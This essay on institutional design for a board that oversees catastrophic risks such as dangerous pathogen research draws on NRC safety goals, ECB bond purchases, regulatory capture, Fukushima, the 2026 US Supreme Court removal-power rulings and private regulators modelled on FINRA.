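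Engineers calculate risks this small by probabilistic risk assessment, because nobody can observe them. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a power cut, and multiply the yearly chance of each by the chance that every safeguard against it fails. Suppose a plant loses outside power once in 50 years, its backup generators fail 1 time in 1,000, and in 1 of 5 such failures nobody restores power in time. That sequence damages the core about once in 250,000 years. Engineers add up the frequencies of all such sequences to get the plant's total.

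Even so, the last steps from a damaged core to a death depend on the weather, the evacuation and much else, so the NRC relies mainly on two earlier steps as stand-ins. The plant below is imaginary.

| Yearly chance | How engineers get it | Imaginary plant | NRC benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe core damage | Sum of all accident sequences | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Large release before neighbours can evacuate | Multiply by a 1-in-10 chance that the containment building fails early | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
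| Prompt death of an average person within a mile | Multiply by a 1-in-20 chance that such a release kills them | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 2 million |

This plant passes, but a plant that failed would not automatically lose its licence, because the commissioners decided in 1990 that the estimates were too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. The NRC uses the goals mostly to judge whether its rules as a whole are strict enough. If a plant's chance of core damage is above 1 in 10,000, the NRC expects any licence change the owner proposes to reduce the risk or leave it the same. When the staff want to impose a new safety requirement on existing plants, they first ask whether it would substantially reduce the chance of core damage, and then whether the benefit justifies the cost.

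The NRC's experience is a warning to anyone who wants a numerical trigger for a catastrophe board. Its engineers could learn from operating plants, component failures and one partly melted core, yet the commissioners still would not base licensing decisions on numerical risk estimates. A board judging an unprecedented experiment would have much less evidence to work from.

The NRC also failed to make one trigger work. Its 1986 policy proposed a further guideline that the chance of a "large release" of radioactive material should be below 1 in a million a year. The staff spent years trying to define "large" but gave up in 1993, after finding that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives it was supposed to represent. A legislature that adds a round number because it sounds simple can unintentionally make the goal a thousand times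 stricter.

The goals leave out several things people care about. They concern deaths, so an accident that made a region uninhabitable without killing anyone would not breach them. NRC staff raised this in 1997, citing Chernobyl. In 2000 they suggested a general statement about environmental harm, but the commissioners declined to issue one. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most of the advisory committee wanted to explore wider changes, but the commissioners only had the staff update their cost-benefit guidance.

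The objectives also limit the risk to each individual, regardless of how many people are exposed. A plant beside a city and one in a desert face the same limit. A fleet of 100 reactors, each exactly at the core-damage benchmark, would have one severe accident a century on average. The 1980 draft gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once by raising the number of prompt deaths to the power of 1.2, so an accident killing 1,000 people counted as about 4,000 deaths. The final version has no such weighting. The calculations also do not capture how well people run the plant, though operators' mistakes were a large part of what went wrong at Three Mile Island.

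A measure can also become outdated as technology changes. "Core damage" suits reactors with solid fuel cooled by water but means little in a design whose fuel is already liquid. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes the NRC's plan for a risk measure that would work for any type of reactor.

### How the European Central Bank came to buy government bonds

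The ECB's main task under the EU treaties is to keep prices stable, while governments control taxes, spending and most other economic policy. The treaties forbid it to buy bonds directly from governments, so that politicians cannot use it to pay for deficits. It may buy bonds from banks and investors who already own them.

In the summer of 2012, investors feared that Spain and Italry might leave the euro and demanded much higher interest on their bonds. That September the ECB announced that it would buy the bonds of troubled euro countries, with no limit fixed in advance, if their governments accepted the conditions of a European rescue programme. The announcement calmed investors, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the plan. Peter Gauweiler, a conservative Bavarian politician, still challenged the plan in Germany's Federal Constitutional Court. In 2014 the court said that the ECB had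 probably exceeded its powers and, for the first time, referred a question to the European Court of Justice.

The ECB argued that fear of a break-up had cut the link between its own interest rate and the rates that Spaniards and Italians paid, so it could not steer prices without calming the bond market. Its critics answered that rescuing governments from their creditors is economic policy, and that tying the purchases to a rescue programme proved it. In June 2015 the European Court of Justice ruled for the bank, holding that a measure aimed at price stability remains monetary policy even if it also helps governments to borrow.

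By then the ECB had started a much bigger programme. Inflation had fallen below zero, the bank's interest rates were already about as low as it thought they could go, and in January 2015 it announced large purchases of government bonds across the euro area. By late 2019 these came to more than €2 trillion. Heinrich Weiss, a German businessman, was among those who sued. The European court upheld this programme too, in December 2018, but in May 2020 the German court refused to accept the ruling, by seven votes to one. The German judges objected that the ECB had not shown that it had weighed its inflation goal against the effects on savers, house prices and public debt, though they did not find that it had financed governments illegally. They gave the bank three months to show that it had weighed these effects. The ECB supplied documents, the German parliament declared itself satisfied, and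 the purchases went on.

Defenders of the ECB have a strong practical case. The treaties set the goal and allow the bank to trade in bonds, and every member state would have had to agree to amend them, by which time the euro could have collapsed. The German judges' best point was that if a court accepts the bank's own description of its purpose and looks only for obvious mistakes, the bank in effect decides how far its powers extend. Tucker, a central banker himself, thinks the ECB should have consulted elected politicians before doing something that neither legislators nor the public had foreseen. The German government did publicly support the 2012 plan, but informal support gives voters no formal decision for which they can hold anyone accountable.

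The courts were also slow. The European ruling came nearly three years after the first announcement, and the German ruling came more than five years after the second.

A catastrophe board could expand in the same way. Suppose its purpose is to prevent laboratory accidents and it is allowed to take "necessary measures". It starts by inspecting laboratories, then finds that controlling sales of DNA-synthesis machines would prevent more accidents, and later that vetting graduate students would prevent more still. Each step serves the purpose but has side effects on people the legislature never discussed. A closed list of powers would stop this expansion at the first step, but it would also stop the board from using good ideas that nobody had thought of in advance.

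### Remits that count only accidents

A remit can also be so narrow that the board overlooks the harm its caution does. In 1974 Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power, and gave its regulatory role to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC later wrote in a letter that it had "only one mission", the adequate protection of the public and the environment. An official with that mission can expect blame for licensing a reactor that melts down. If he delays a safe reactor and a coal plant runs for another year in its place, the pollution kills people, but their deaths won't be traced to his decision.

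In 1980, the advisory committee estimated that pollution from a coal plant causes between 10 and 200 deaths for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90 percent of the time produces about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, so delaying it for a year and burning coal instead would cause between 8 and 160 deaths. Suppose the NRC spends that year on a redesign that cuts the annual chance of core damage from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. Over 60 years of operation, the redesign would prevent 0.003 accidents on average. Even with the lowest coal estimate, it would prevent more deaths than the delay causes only if the average core-damage accident killed more than about 2,700 people. Most would kill far fewer because the containment would usually hold.

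The result depends on what replaces the reactor. If wind turbines supply the electricity, the delay causes almost no deaths and the redesign is probably worthwhile. Modern American coal plants are also cleaner than those of 1980. A board would have to estimate all this, which would take it into energy policy, a subject its members may know little about.

One general goal of the 1986 policy was that nuclear power should be about as dangerous as, or less dangerous than, other practical ways of generating electricity, such as coal. But the policy's numerical objectives compared a plant's risks only with those of everyday accidents and cancer, so the comparison with coal did not affect the tests that engineers ran.

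Supporters of the narrow remit reply that strictness protects the industry as well as the public. The commissioners made this argument in 1986, when they warned that a severe accident could erode confidence in nuclear power even if it hurt nobody. It is also unclear how much the NRC is to blame for the shortage of new reactors. It licensed two at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. Largely because of construction problems, they cost more than twice what was planned, and the second did not start until 2024.

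Congress moved some way towards the critics in the ADVANCE Act of July 2024. The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement so that licensing would be efficient and would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits to society. It kept the duty of adequate protection, so safety still ranks first and speed and benefits second, roughly as Tucker recommends. Donald Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He ordered a "wholesale revision" of the NRC's rules and set a deadline of 18 months for decisions on new reactors. He also told the agency to consider the economic and military benefits of nuclear power as well as safety, but did not say how much weight each should get.

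The revision is well under way. Law360's *NRC Targets Red Tape In Broad Overhaul Of Reactor Regs* reported in September 2026 that the NRC had proposed an overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules. In October the NRC completed its first major change to reactor regulations under the order, which lets companies reuse data from reactors that the energy and defence departments have tested. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that opponents, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, feared that secret military data would escape independent review. The NRC replied that it would still judge every application itself and that no safety requirement had changed. A rule published on 3 November sets strict deadlines for hearings on contested licences. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), the most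 complex cases will usually follow an 18-month schedule.

The committee that drafted the first safety goals has lost part of its remit. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) describes a rule of 17 November that limits the committee to the reviews the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The committee will no longer routinely review licence renewals or the NRC's safety research, and it can no longer recommend a new rule and expect an answer within 90 days. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. Its chairman welcomed the rule as a reflection of the committee's mission.

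None of these three final rules changes the safety goals. But the NRC can keep the same goals and check less thoroughly whether a plant meets them, because it has less time and fewer people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the NRC had lost its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows", and the White House wants to cut nearly 200 more posts. Faster reviews may still prove as good as slow ones, but severe accidents are so rare that it will take decades for the safety record to show whether they are.

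### How much to leave to the board

Giandomenico Majone, a scholar of regulation, concluded that the less certain the science, the more discretion an agency needs. His *Reforming Standard-Setting* (1982) points out that limits on chemicals and radiation rest on weak science, so regulators should revise them whenever the evidence improves. Legislatures rarely find time to amend a number in a statute. Majone therefore argued against writing everything down, although a legislature that has watched the ECB will want to.

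He took his examples from Europe. In West Germany and France, limits on toxic substances at work were not part of the legal code. Inspectors used them, along with whatever else they knew about a substance, to advise factories and monitor conditions. In Britain, a committee under Lord Robens recommended in 1972 that law should state broad aims and leave the details to codes of practice. Inspectors would mainly give advice, but if they found a serious hazard, they could issue a prohibition notice without going to court. The notice would order a factory to stop using a machine or process if it had not complied within a set time. Parliament adopted a version of this power in 1974. A catastrophe board would need a power much like it, to issue specific orders under a broad aim.

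Majone thought that such a system needs skilled and honest inspectors, a public that tolerates official discretion, serious penalties, and workers and citizens who take an active interest. He reported that many American analysts doubted it would work in the United States. The last condition is the hardest to meet for catastrophic risks. Factory workers see the machine that might injure them whenever they are at work, but public interest in a disaster that hasn't happened fades, as it did over the New Orleans levees.

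Those who fear overreach give the opposite advice. Baltensperger (2019), reviewing Tucker's book, warns that vague objectives can leave an agency with unconstrained discretion and no protection against capture by the industry it oversees. The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because the uncertainty Majone describes is mostly about facts, while Tucker worries mostly about goals. A statute can fix how much risk is acceptable and which orders the board may give. The board can then decide which viruses are dangerous enough to matter and what precautions they need, and revise those decisions every year.

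Majone proposed a similar separation. He complained that American regulators mixed health, cost and feasibility into a single number, so nobody could tell whether it was a goal or a compromise. Soviet regulators at least claimed to set one limit on health grounds alone and a second, temporary limit based on what factories could currently achieve. He admitted that experts disagreed about how far they did so in practice.

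The separation is weak if the board may choose its own method of estimation, because it can then move the result across a fixed limit, for example by switching from the median to the average. As a remedy, Majone praised the "paper hearings" that American courts had required of the Environmental Protection Agency, in which the agency had to publish its evidence and methods, together with outside criticism and its replies. A board that follows this procedure can still choose a convenient method, but outsiders can see which method it chose.

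### A model remit, tested on mousepox

Suppose a legislature wants a board that can halt one class of activity, experiments that make human diseases more dangerous. A short remit might read as follows, though the numbers are only illustrations and the legislature would have to debate them.

1. Purpose. The board shall prevent epidemics that begin with a laboratory accident.
2. Objective. No project may have more than a 1-in-1-million chance a year of starting an epidemic that kills over 10,000 people. All permitted projects together may not exceed 1 in 50,000. Within these limits, the board shall choose the conditions that hinder research least.
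3. Powers. The board may refuse, halt or attach conditions to any experiment that its staff reasonably expect to make a pathogen that infects people more contagious or more deadly. It has no other powers.
4. Trigger. The board must refuse or halt a project if the median of its members' estimates exceeds either limit. If only the average does, the project waits for a second review by an outside team.
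5. Exclusions. The board may not control publication, research funding or the response to natural outbreaks.
6. Emergencies. If stopping a project would itself endanger many lives, or if the board finds a grave danger outside its powers, it shall ask the elected government to decide. The government may suspend a limit or extend the board's powers for one named project, for 60 days. It must publish the decision as soon as that is safe, and only new legislation can prolong it.

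The second clause has a combined limit because the nuclear goals lack one. The fourth uses both the median and the average, so that a lone dissenter can force a second review but cannot stop a project. The sixth covers a laboratory that is the only possible source of a vaccine. It follows Tucker's view that setting aside a fixed standard in a particular case is a political judgement, so the board should seek approval for any such exception and disclose it.

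An Australian experiment, published in 2001, falls just outside this remit. Scientists were trying to build a virus that would control plagues of mice by making them infertile. They added a gene for an immune-system protein to mousepox, a relative of smallpox. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that the scientists had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but the result suggested that the same method might make smallpox resistant to vaccines.

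The board could not have acted on this under its ordinary powers. The virus was harmless to people, so the third clause would not have applied, and the chance that an escape would start a human epidemic was practically zero. The danger was in what other people might learn from the paper, and the fifth clause bars the board from intervening in publication.

Legislators could close the gap by extending the third clause to animal viruses and deleting the ban on controlling publication. The board would then supervise a large part of veterinary science and act as a censor, so it would need different expertise and probably much more public support. A smaller amendment would require any laboratory whose altered virus unexpectedly defeats a vaccine to tell the board within a few days and pause the work until the board replies. The board could then use the sixth clause to ask the government for a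 decision before the results become public.

This amendment also risks expanding the remit. If laboratories reported such surprises every year and the government granted a new 60-day extension each time, the board would regulate animal viruses without any vote on whether it should. The sixth clause should therefore allow only one extension for each type of danger, after which the board could continue to regulate that danger only if the legislature changed the remit.

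## Who appoints, funds and can dismiss the board

A government that dislikes a board's decisions can replace its members without changing its remit. Suppose the board in the model remit has seven members. Four put a project's yearly risk at 1 in 100,000 and three put it at 1 in 10 million. The median is above the limit of 1 in a million, so the board must refuse the project. If the government replaces one of the four with someone who agrees with the other three, the median falls to 1 in 10 million. The average is still above the limit, so the board can only hold the project for a second review. If the government replaces all four with people who agree with the other three, the average also falls below the limit and the same project goes ahead.

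### Choosing the members

A president who picks the members alone can choose people who agree with him, so many laws require someone else's consent. The US Senate must confirm members of the Federal Reserve Board and most regulatory commissions, which makes an extreme candidate harder to appoint. Confirmation is a weak check when the president's party controls the Senate. A president can also leave seats empty if the remaining members suit him.

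Rules on qualifications are meant to keep out loyalists who know nothing about the subject. Justice Neil Gorsuch's concurring opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes William Humphrey, a former congressman who lost a Senate race and in 1925 joined the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices. Gorsuch writes that Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican party, perhaps along with his ties to timber companies that the commission had recently investigated.

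Strict qualifications can create conflicts of interest. If a law reserves seats for virologists who have worked with dangerous pathogens, most candidates will come from the laboratories that the board oversees. Some laws also require political balance. At the FTC, for instance, no more than three of the five members may belong to one party, but a president can satisfy that rule by appointing an independent who shares his views.

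### How long a term has to be

Staggered terms end in different years, so that a new president inherits most of the board. Longer terms leave a president fewer seats to fill. If nobody leaves early, the share of seats a president fills in four years is four divided by the term length in years.

| Board | Seats | Length of term | Terms that end in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) | 5 | 5 years | 4 |
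| Federal Trade Commission | 5 | 7 years | About 3 |
| Federal Reserve Board | 7 | 14 years | 2 |

A one-term president can therefore fill a majority of the NRC without dismissing anyone. A term has to last at least eight years to prevent that, however many seats the board has. Even 14-year terms give less protection than they appear to in the table, because many Federal Reserve governors leave early and each departure gives the president another appointment.

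Members who hope for a second term also have a reason to please whoever can grant it. The European Central Bank avoids this by giving its executive board members a single eight-year term. Only the EU's highest court can remove them.

### Money and later jobs

A legislature can punish a board by cutting its budget, so some boards have their own source of money. The Federal Reserve pays its costs from its own income rather than an annual grant from Congress. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve for the same reason, but guaranteed money is of little use if the president controls the person who has to request it. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom Donald Trump had chosen, announced that it would not take its next instalment.

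Industry fees can fund a board in place of taxes, but they may give the industry bargaining power. Since 1992 drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review new medicines. Congress renews the fees every five years, after the agency and the companies have negotiated goals that include review deadlines. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his colleagues reported in 2008 that medicines approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the agency's staff disputed their data. A catastrophe board could charge fees more safely if the statute fixed them for ten years or more and the companies had no say in the board's timetable.

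Limits on later employment address the risk that a member will treat a future employer leniently. A Federal Reserve governor who leaves without having served a full term may not work for a bank in the Federal Reserve system for two years, which gives governors a reason to stay. The rule doesn't cover hedge funds or consultancies, but a ban covering every possible employer would discourage good candidates, especially in a small scientific field. A board could pay former members a salary during the ban, which would cost little compared with a bad decision.

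### What counts as evidence of capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies steer the regulator that is supposed to regulate them. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a safety rule would cost one company $50 million and be worth a dollar each to 100 million people. The company will pay lawyers and scientists to fight the rule, while hardly anyone else will defend it. Capture can happen without bribery, because officials often depend on a company for data, meet its engineers every week and gradually come to see problems as the company does.

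A regulator may have good reasons to think a danger is small, so a lenient decision alone doesn't prove capture. Comparing officials with different incentives gives better evidence. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. These patents were also of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them.

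The prospect of a future job can also make officials stricter. Ed deHaan and colleagues followed the careers of 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and found that those who later joined private law firms had generally got tougher results. A law firm wants to hire lawyers who have shown skill in court, whereas a company that applies for patents may value an examiner who has been helpful. A safety official who hopes to work for a laboratory is probably more like the patent examiner.

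Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors at random to some factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed, but it suggests that a catastrophe board should assign the outside teams that review a laboratory instead of letting the laboratory hire them.

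### Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami flooded Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant and knocked out nearly all its power. The cooling failed, and three reactors melted down. Japan's parliament set up an independent commission to investigate the accident under Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a doctor and former head of the country's science council. In July 2012 the commission concluded that the accident was "manmade" and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO).

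The main regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and staff moved between the two. According to the commission, the regulator and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all electricity. The regulator did not make TEPCO fix this. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had earlier told operators they need not prepare for a long power failure, then asked them to write the justification.

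Senior officials could also expect jobs in the industry. The ministry said in 2011 that 68 of its former officials had joined electricity companies over the previous 50 years. One of them, Toru Ishida, ran the government's energy agency until August 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO the following January.

The regulators needed protection from the industry and from their own ministry, rather than from voters, who had not forced them to be lenient. It is less certain that better regulators would have prevented the accident. In 2008 TEPCO's staff calculated that a wave of up to 15.7 metres could strike the site, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The company doubted the estimate and asked outside engineers to study the method. It gave the figure to the regulator four days before the tsunami. An independent agency might have demanded the figure sooner, but it would still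 have had to decide whether to believe the estimate.

In September 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with the Nuclear Regulation Authority, which is attached to the environment ministry. The prime minister appoints its five members for five-year terms with the consent of both houses of parliament. Government guidelines barred the appointment of anyone who had recently worked for a nuclear company. A "no-return" rule limits its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

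The guidelines did not bind the next government. In 2014 it did not reappoint Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist whom power companies considered strict, when his term ended. Its new appointees included Satoru Tanaka, a nuclear engineer who had been a director of an industry association until 2012. The authority has still made decisions that its predecessors probably would not have made. In November 2024 it refused for the first time to let a reactor restart, at Tsuruga, because there might be an active fault beneath it.

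### The dismissals of 2025

Many proposals for a catastrophe board draw on the NRC, which had stronger legal protection than Japan's old regulators. By law, a president may dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 13 June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029, without alleging any of these. A White House spokeswoman said organisations are more effective when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction". Hanson said his dismissal broke the law and long-standing precedent.

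The Supreme Court settled the legal question in a different case. In March 2025 Trump had dismissed the two Democratic members of the FTC, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent involving the same William Humphrey. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey for his politics, and after Humphrey died his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The court ruled that Congress could protect FTC members from such dismissals because the commission's work was partly legislative and partly judicial. Congress went on to create dozens of agencies with similar protection.

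On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to a single president, who needs officials to help him carry out the laws and can answer for what they do only if he can dismiss them. In Roberts's account, the first Congress accepted this in 1789 when it set up the first government departments. The FTC makes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court. Roberts considered all of this executive power, so a president may dismiss its commissioners at will.

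Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, replied that the Constitution does not mention the dismissal of officials and that Congress had protected members of regulatory commissions since 1887. She also argued that the other safeguards of a commission's independence depend on protection from dismissal. A president can defeat a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and a long fixed term gives little protection if the president can end it at any time. When the court ruled, the FTC had two members left, both Republicans.

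Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) similarly concludes that Congress probably can no longer protect members of any commission that exercises executive power. A catastrophe board that could refuse or halt a project would almost certainly exercise that power, because Roberts wrote that an agency does so whenever it "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties.

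The board's staff may also be at risk, and a president who could dismiss its risk analysts could weaken the board without removing any members. The court did not say whether Congress can still protect lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, pointed out in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the majority made no exception for the civil service rules that shield many federal workers from arbitrary dismissal.

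### Presidential control as accountability

Roberts defended the ruling as a victory for democracy. If a president controls the officials, he argued, people know whom to thank or blame for the results, and whom to vote out. He doubted that independence removes politics, since officials free of the president often become more dependent on the members of Congress who oversee them. The Pacific Legal Foundation, which campaigns for limits on government, makes the same case more strongly in *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* (Caruso, 2026), describing the protected commissioners as officials who had "no meaningful check on their power".

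Presidents still had some control over commissions like the FTC. Justice Sotomayor points out that the president usually appointed the chair, could influence the budget through the White House, and could always dismiss a commissioner for neglect or misconduct. Over a dozen presidents had worked under laws like the FTC's. Sotomayor accepts that officials should be responsive, but argues that stability and impartiality matter too and that Congress, which voters also elect, should decide how to balance them.

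Roberts's argument works best where voters can see the results of a president's decisions. They can blame him for a slow passport office. But if he dismisses the people who would have stopped a dangerous experiment, there will most likely be no accident while he is in office, even if he has multiplied the risk by ten, so voters would have nothing to punish him for. They would also be judging him on the economy and many other matters, and a president in his second term cannot run again.

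However, an independent board's results are just as hard to see, and the public doesn't vote on its members. If the president controls the board, voters angry about its decisions can at least remove the president. Whether presidential control makes decisions safer depends on whether the president is more or less cautious than the board. A more cautious president could use the ruling to make the board stricter.

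### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

On the same day, the Supreme Court ruled five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) that Lisa Cook could stay on the Federal Reserve Board while her lawsuit continued. In August 2025, the head of the federal housing agency, whom the president can dismiss at will, had accused Cook of mortgage fraud. Trump demanded her resignation on social media and then announced her dismissal. No president had tried to dismiss a governor before in the central bank's 111 years.

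The law lets a president dismiss a governor "for cause" but does not define the term. The government argued that the president alone decides what counts as cause. Roberts answered that this would leave governors with little more protection than at-will employees, since any alleged misstep, past or present, could serve as a pretext. A court has to consider how serious the misconduct was and how closely it relates to the governor's work. Before dismissing a governor, the president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a way to reply and a deadline for doing so. The court did not decide whether the accusation against Cook was true or serious enough to justify dismissal, and Trump may try again if he follows the procedure.

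Roberts justified the exception with history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that its currency became nearly worthless, and it realised that it had to limit its own power to print money. It chartered a bank whose directors answered to private shareholders. The First and Second Banks of the United States followed in 1791 and 1816, and presidents controlled neither. In Roberts's view, the Federal Reserve continues that tradition.

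This argument is close to Kydland and Prescott's case for committing to policies in advance, which applies to unsafe laboratories as well as to printing money. But the court accepted the argument because the founders had acted on it, and the founders created no independent body to oversee dangerous experiments. Sotomayor asked why only monetary policy should qualify, and the majority gave no general principle that would help a new board.

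Four justices dissented in *Cook*. Clarence Thomas thought that the governors' protection from dismissal was unconstitutional and that the law gave no right to a hearing. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch objected mainly that the court should have ruled quickly and briefly on an interim request. Amy Coney Barrett also thought the majority had decided too much. *SCOTUS*, a summary by the law firm Jones Day, quotes her asking whether all of the Federal Reserve's existing regulatory powers are closely enough connected to monetary policy.

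Her question matters for any proposal to put a catastrophe board inside the central bank. A veto over pathogen research has hardly any link to monetary policy. In a footnote, the majority said it was not suggesting that Congress could give the Federal Reserve new regulatory powers with only a weak link to monetary policy.

### What Congress can still write into the law

The Congressional Research Service lists several tools that *Slaughter* leaves in place. Congress can require the Senate to confirm members, set a quorum (the minimum number of members who must be present), and require more than a simple majority for a decision.

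These tools could protect a catastrophe board if the law made refusal the default. Suppose a project is illegal until five of the board's seven members approve it. If the president dismisses three members, the remaining four cannot approve anything, so the projects he favours stay illegal until the Senate confirms replacements. A president who wants quick approvals therefore has a reason not to dismiss members, even though he is free to do so. If the law instead allowed every project that the board had not vetoed, dismissing three members could let them all go ahead.

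It would not stop a president whose party controls the Senate and confirms anyone he names. He could also threaten to dismiss members until five of them voted yes. Congress would also have to bar temporary appointees, or he could fill the seats without waiting for the Senate. A president hostile to research could halt all of it by leaving three seats empty. The Congressional Research Service warns that such rules may prevent an agency from acting quickly, or at all.

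### Boards outside the president's control

Another possibility is to give the board no executive power. The majority in *Slaughter* said that Congress may set up independent agencies to help it with its own work, and distinguished executive power from investigating and informing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, already works this way under a head who serves a 15-year term. A catastrophe board on this model could examine laboratories that agreed to cooperate, publish its estimates and recommend laws.

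Congress could not easily turn such advice into orders. A 1985 law on the budget deficit required the head of the audit office to calculate spending cuts that the president then had to carry out. The Supreme Court struck this down in 1986 because Congress could remove that official and so could not give him a part in executing the law. The courts would probably strike down a catastrophe board whose reports automatically made an experiment illegal for the same reason. Advisers may also have no job security. In July 2014 officials replaced 11 members, nearly half, of the biosecurity board that had reviewed the bird-flu papers, and told them by email.

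Making the board a private body is another way round *Slaughter*. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for stockbrokers, and inspects and punishes them, under the supervision of the SEC. FINRA also inspired the plans for an industry-funded AI body. *Move Fast and Delegate Things*, a 2026 paper by Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, sets out the case for private experts (summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026). The case is that the government knows less about AI than the companies do, its procedures are too slow, and its institutions are badly suited to the large investments that safety research needs. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than a US agency. Frazier calls this argument serious but incomplete, because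 audited self-regulation has repeatedly failed in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers.

One of those barriers is the private nondelegation doctrine, which limits the government power that Congress can give to private parties. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers set working hours and wages for their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law that let coal producers propose prices but left the decision to a public commission. A private body may therefore propose and assist, but a public agency must keep the power to make the final decision.

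The timing of public review also matters. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably may not expel a firm before the SEC has had a chance to review the decision, because expulsion could destroy the firm before the review began. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, argues that a private body with power to block an AI model would raise the same concern, since years of work and billions of dollars could depend on one refusal. A private board on catastrophic risks would face this objection whenever it closed a laboratory.

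The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which campaigns for business freedom, also objects that FINRA's leaders were not appointed in the way the Constitution requires for officers who exercise executive power. Supervision by the SEC may not fix this if FINRA's leaders exercise such power themselves.

Even if the courts accept a private board, *Slaughter* limits its independence from the president. The nondelegation doctrine requires that the public supervisor be free to overturn the board's decisions, and the president can now dismiss the supervisor, so he can control those decisions indirectly. Closer supervision would strengthen the board's legal position but make it less independent.

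Supervision is also needed to prevent capture by the regulated companies. *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, points out that FINRA oversees more than 3,200 firms, whereas a private AI regulator might start with only a handful. Each company could then have great influence over its regulator. The article calls for federal review with real force and argues that members should not decide which companies the rules cover. Few laboratories work with the most dangerous pathogens, so a private board for them would need the same safeguards.

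The third route is through the states. The federal Constitution's rule about the president does not apply to state officials, and many states already divide executive power by electing an attorney general separately from the governor. If its own constitution allows, a state could therefore create a catastrophe board whose members serve long terms and can be dismissed only for cause.

A state board would have limited power. Federal law overrides conflicting state law and reserves some subjects for the federal government, including radiation safety at nuclear plants. States generally cannot regulate federal facilities either, so a New York board could not have stopped the collider at Brookhaven, a federal laboratory in New York. A private laboratory could move to another state, and an epidemic that started there could cross the border. A state board would be most useful if companies badly wanted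 to stay in the state, or if several large states adopted the same rules.

### The European Union's limit on discretion

The EU has a different limit on delegation, which comes from a case that Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, won in 1958. The European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the EU, had let two private bodies in Brussels collect charges that kept scrap metal cheap. The European Court of Justice annulled the charges. It held that an institution may delegate clearly defined powers that a court can check against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy, because the treaties gave that responsibility to the institution.

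The Meroni doctrine concerns how much discretion the body has, whereas *Slaughter* concerns whether the president can dismiss the people who use the power. A US board that applied an exact limit of 1 in a million would therefore still have to answer to the president. In Europe, such a limit would help to make the board lawful, while Posner's ban on "undue" risk would probably leave it too much discretion.

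The European court has since relaxed the rule somewhat. In 2014 it ruled that the EU's securities regulator could, in an emergency, ban short selling, a way of betting that a price will fall. The British government had argued that imposing such a ban required policy judgements. The court replied that the law set conditions for a ban, required the regulator to consult others and made each ban temporary. On similar grounds, the court might allow a catastrophe board to halt an experiment.

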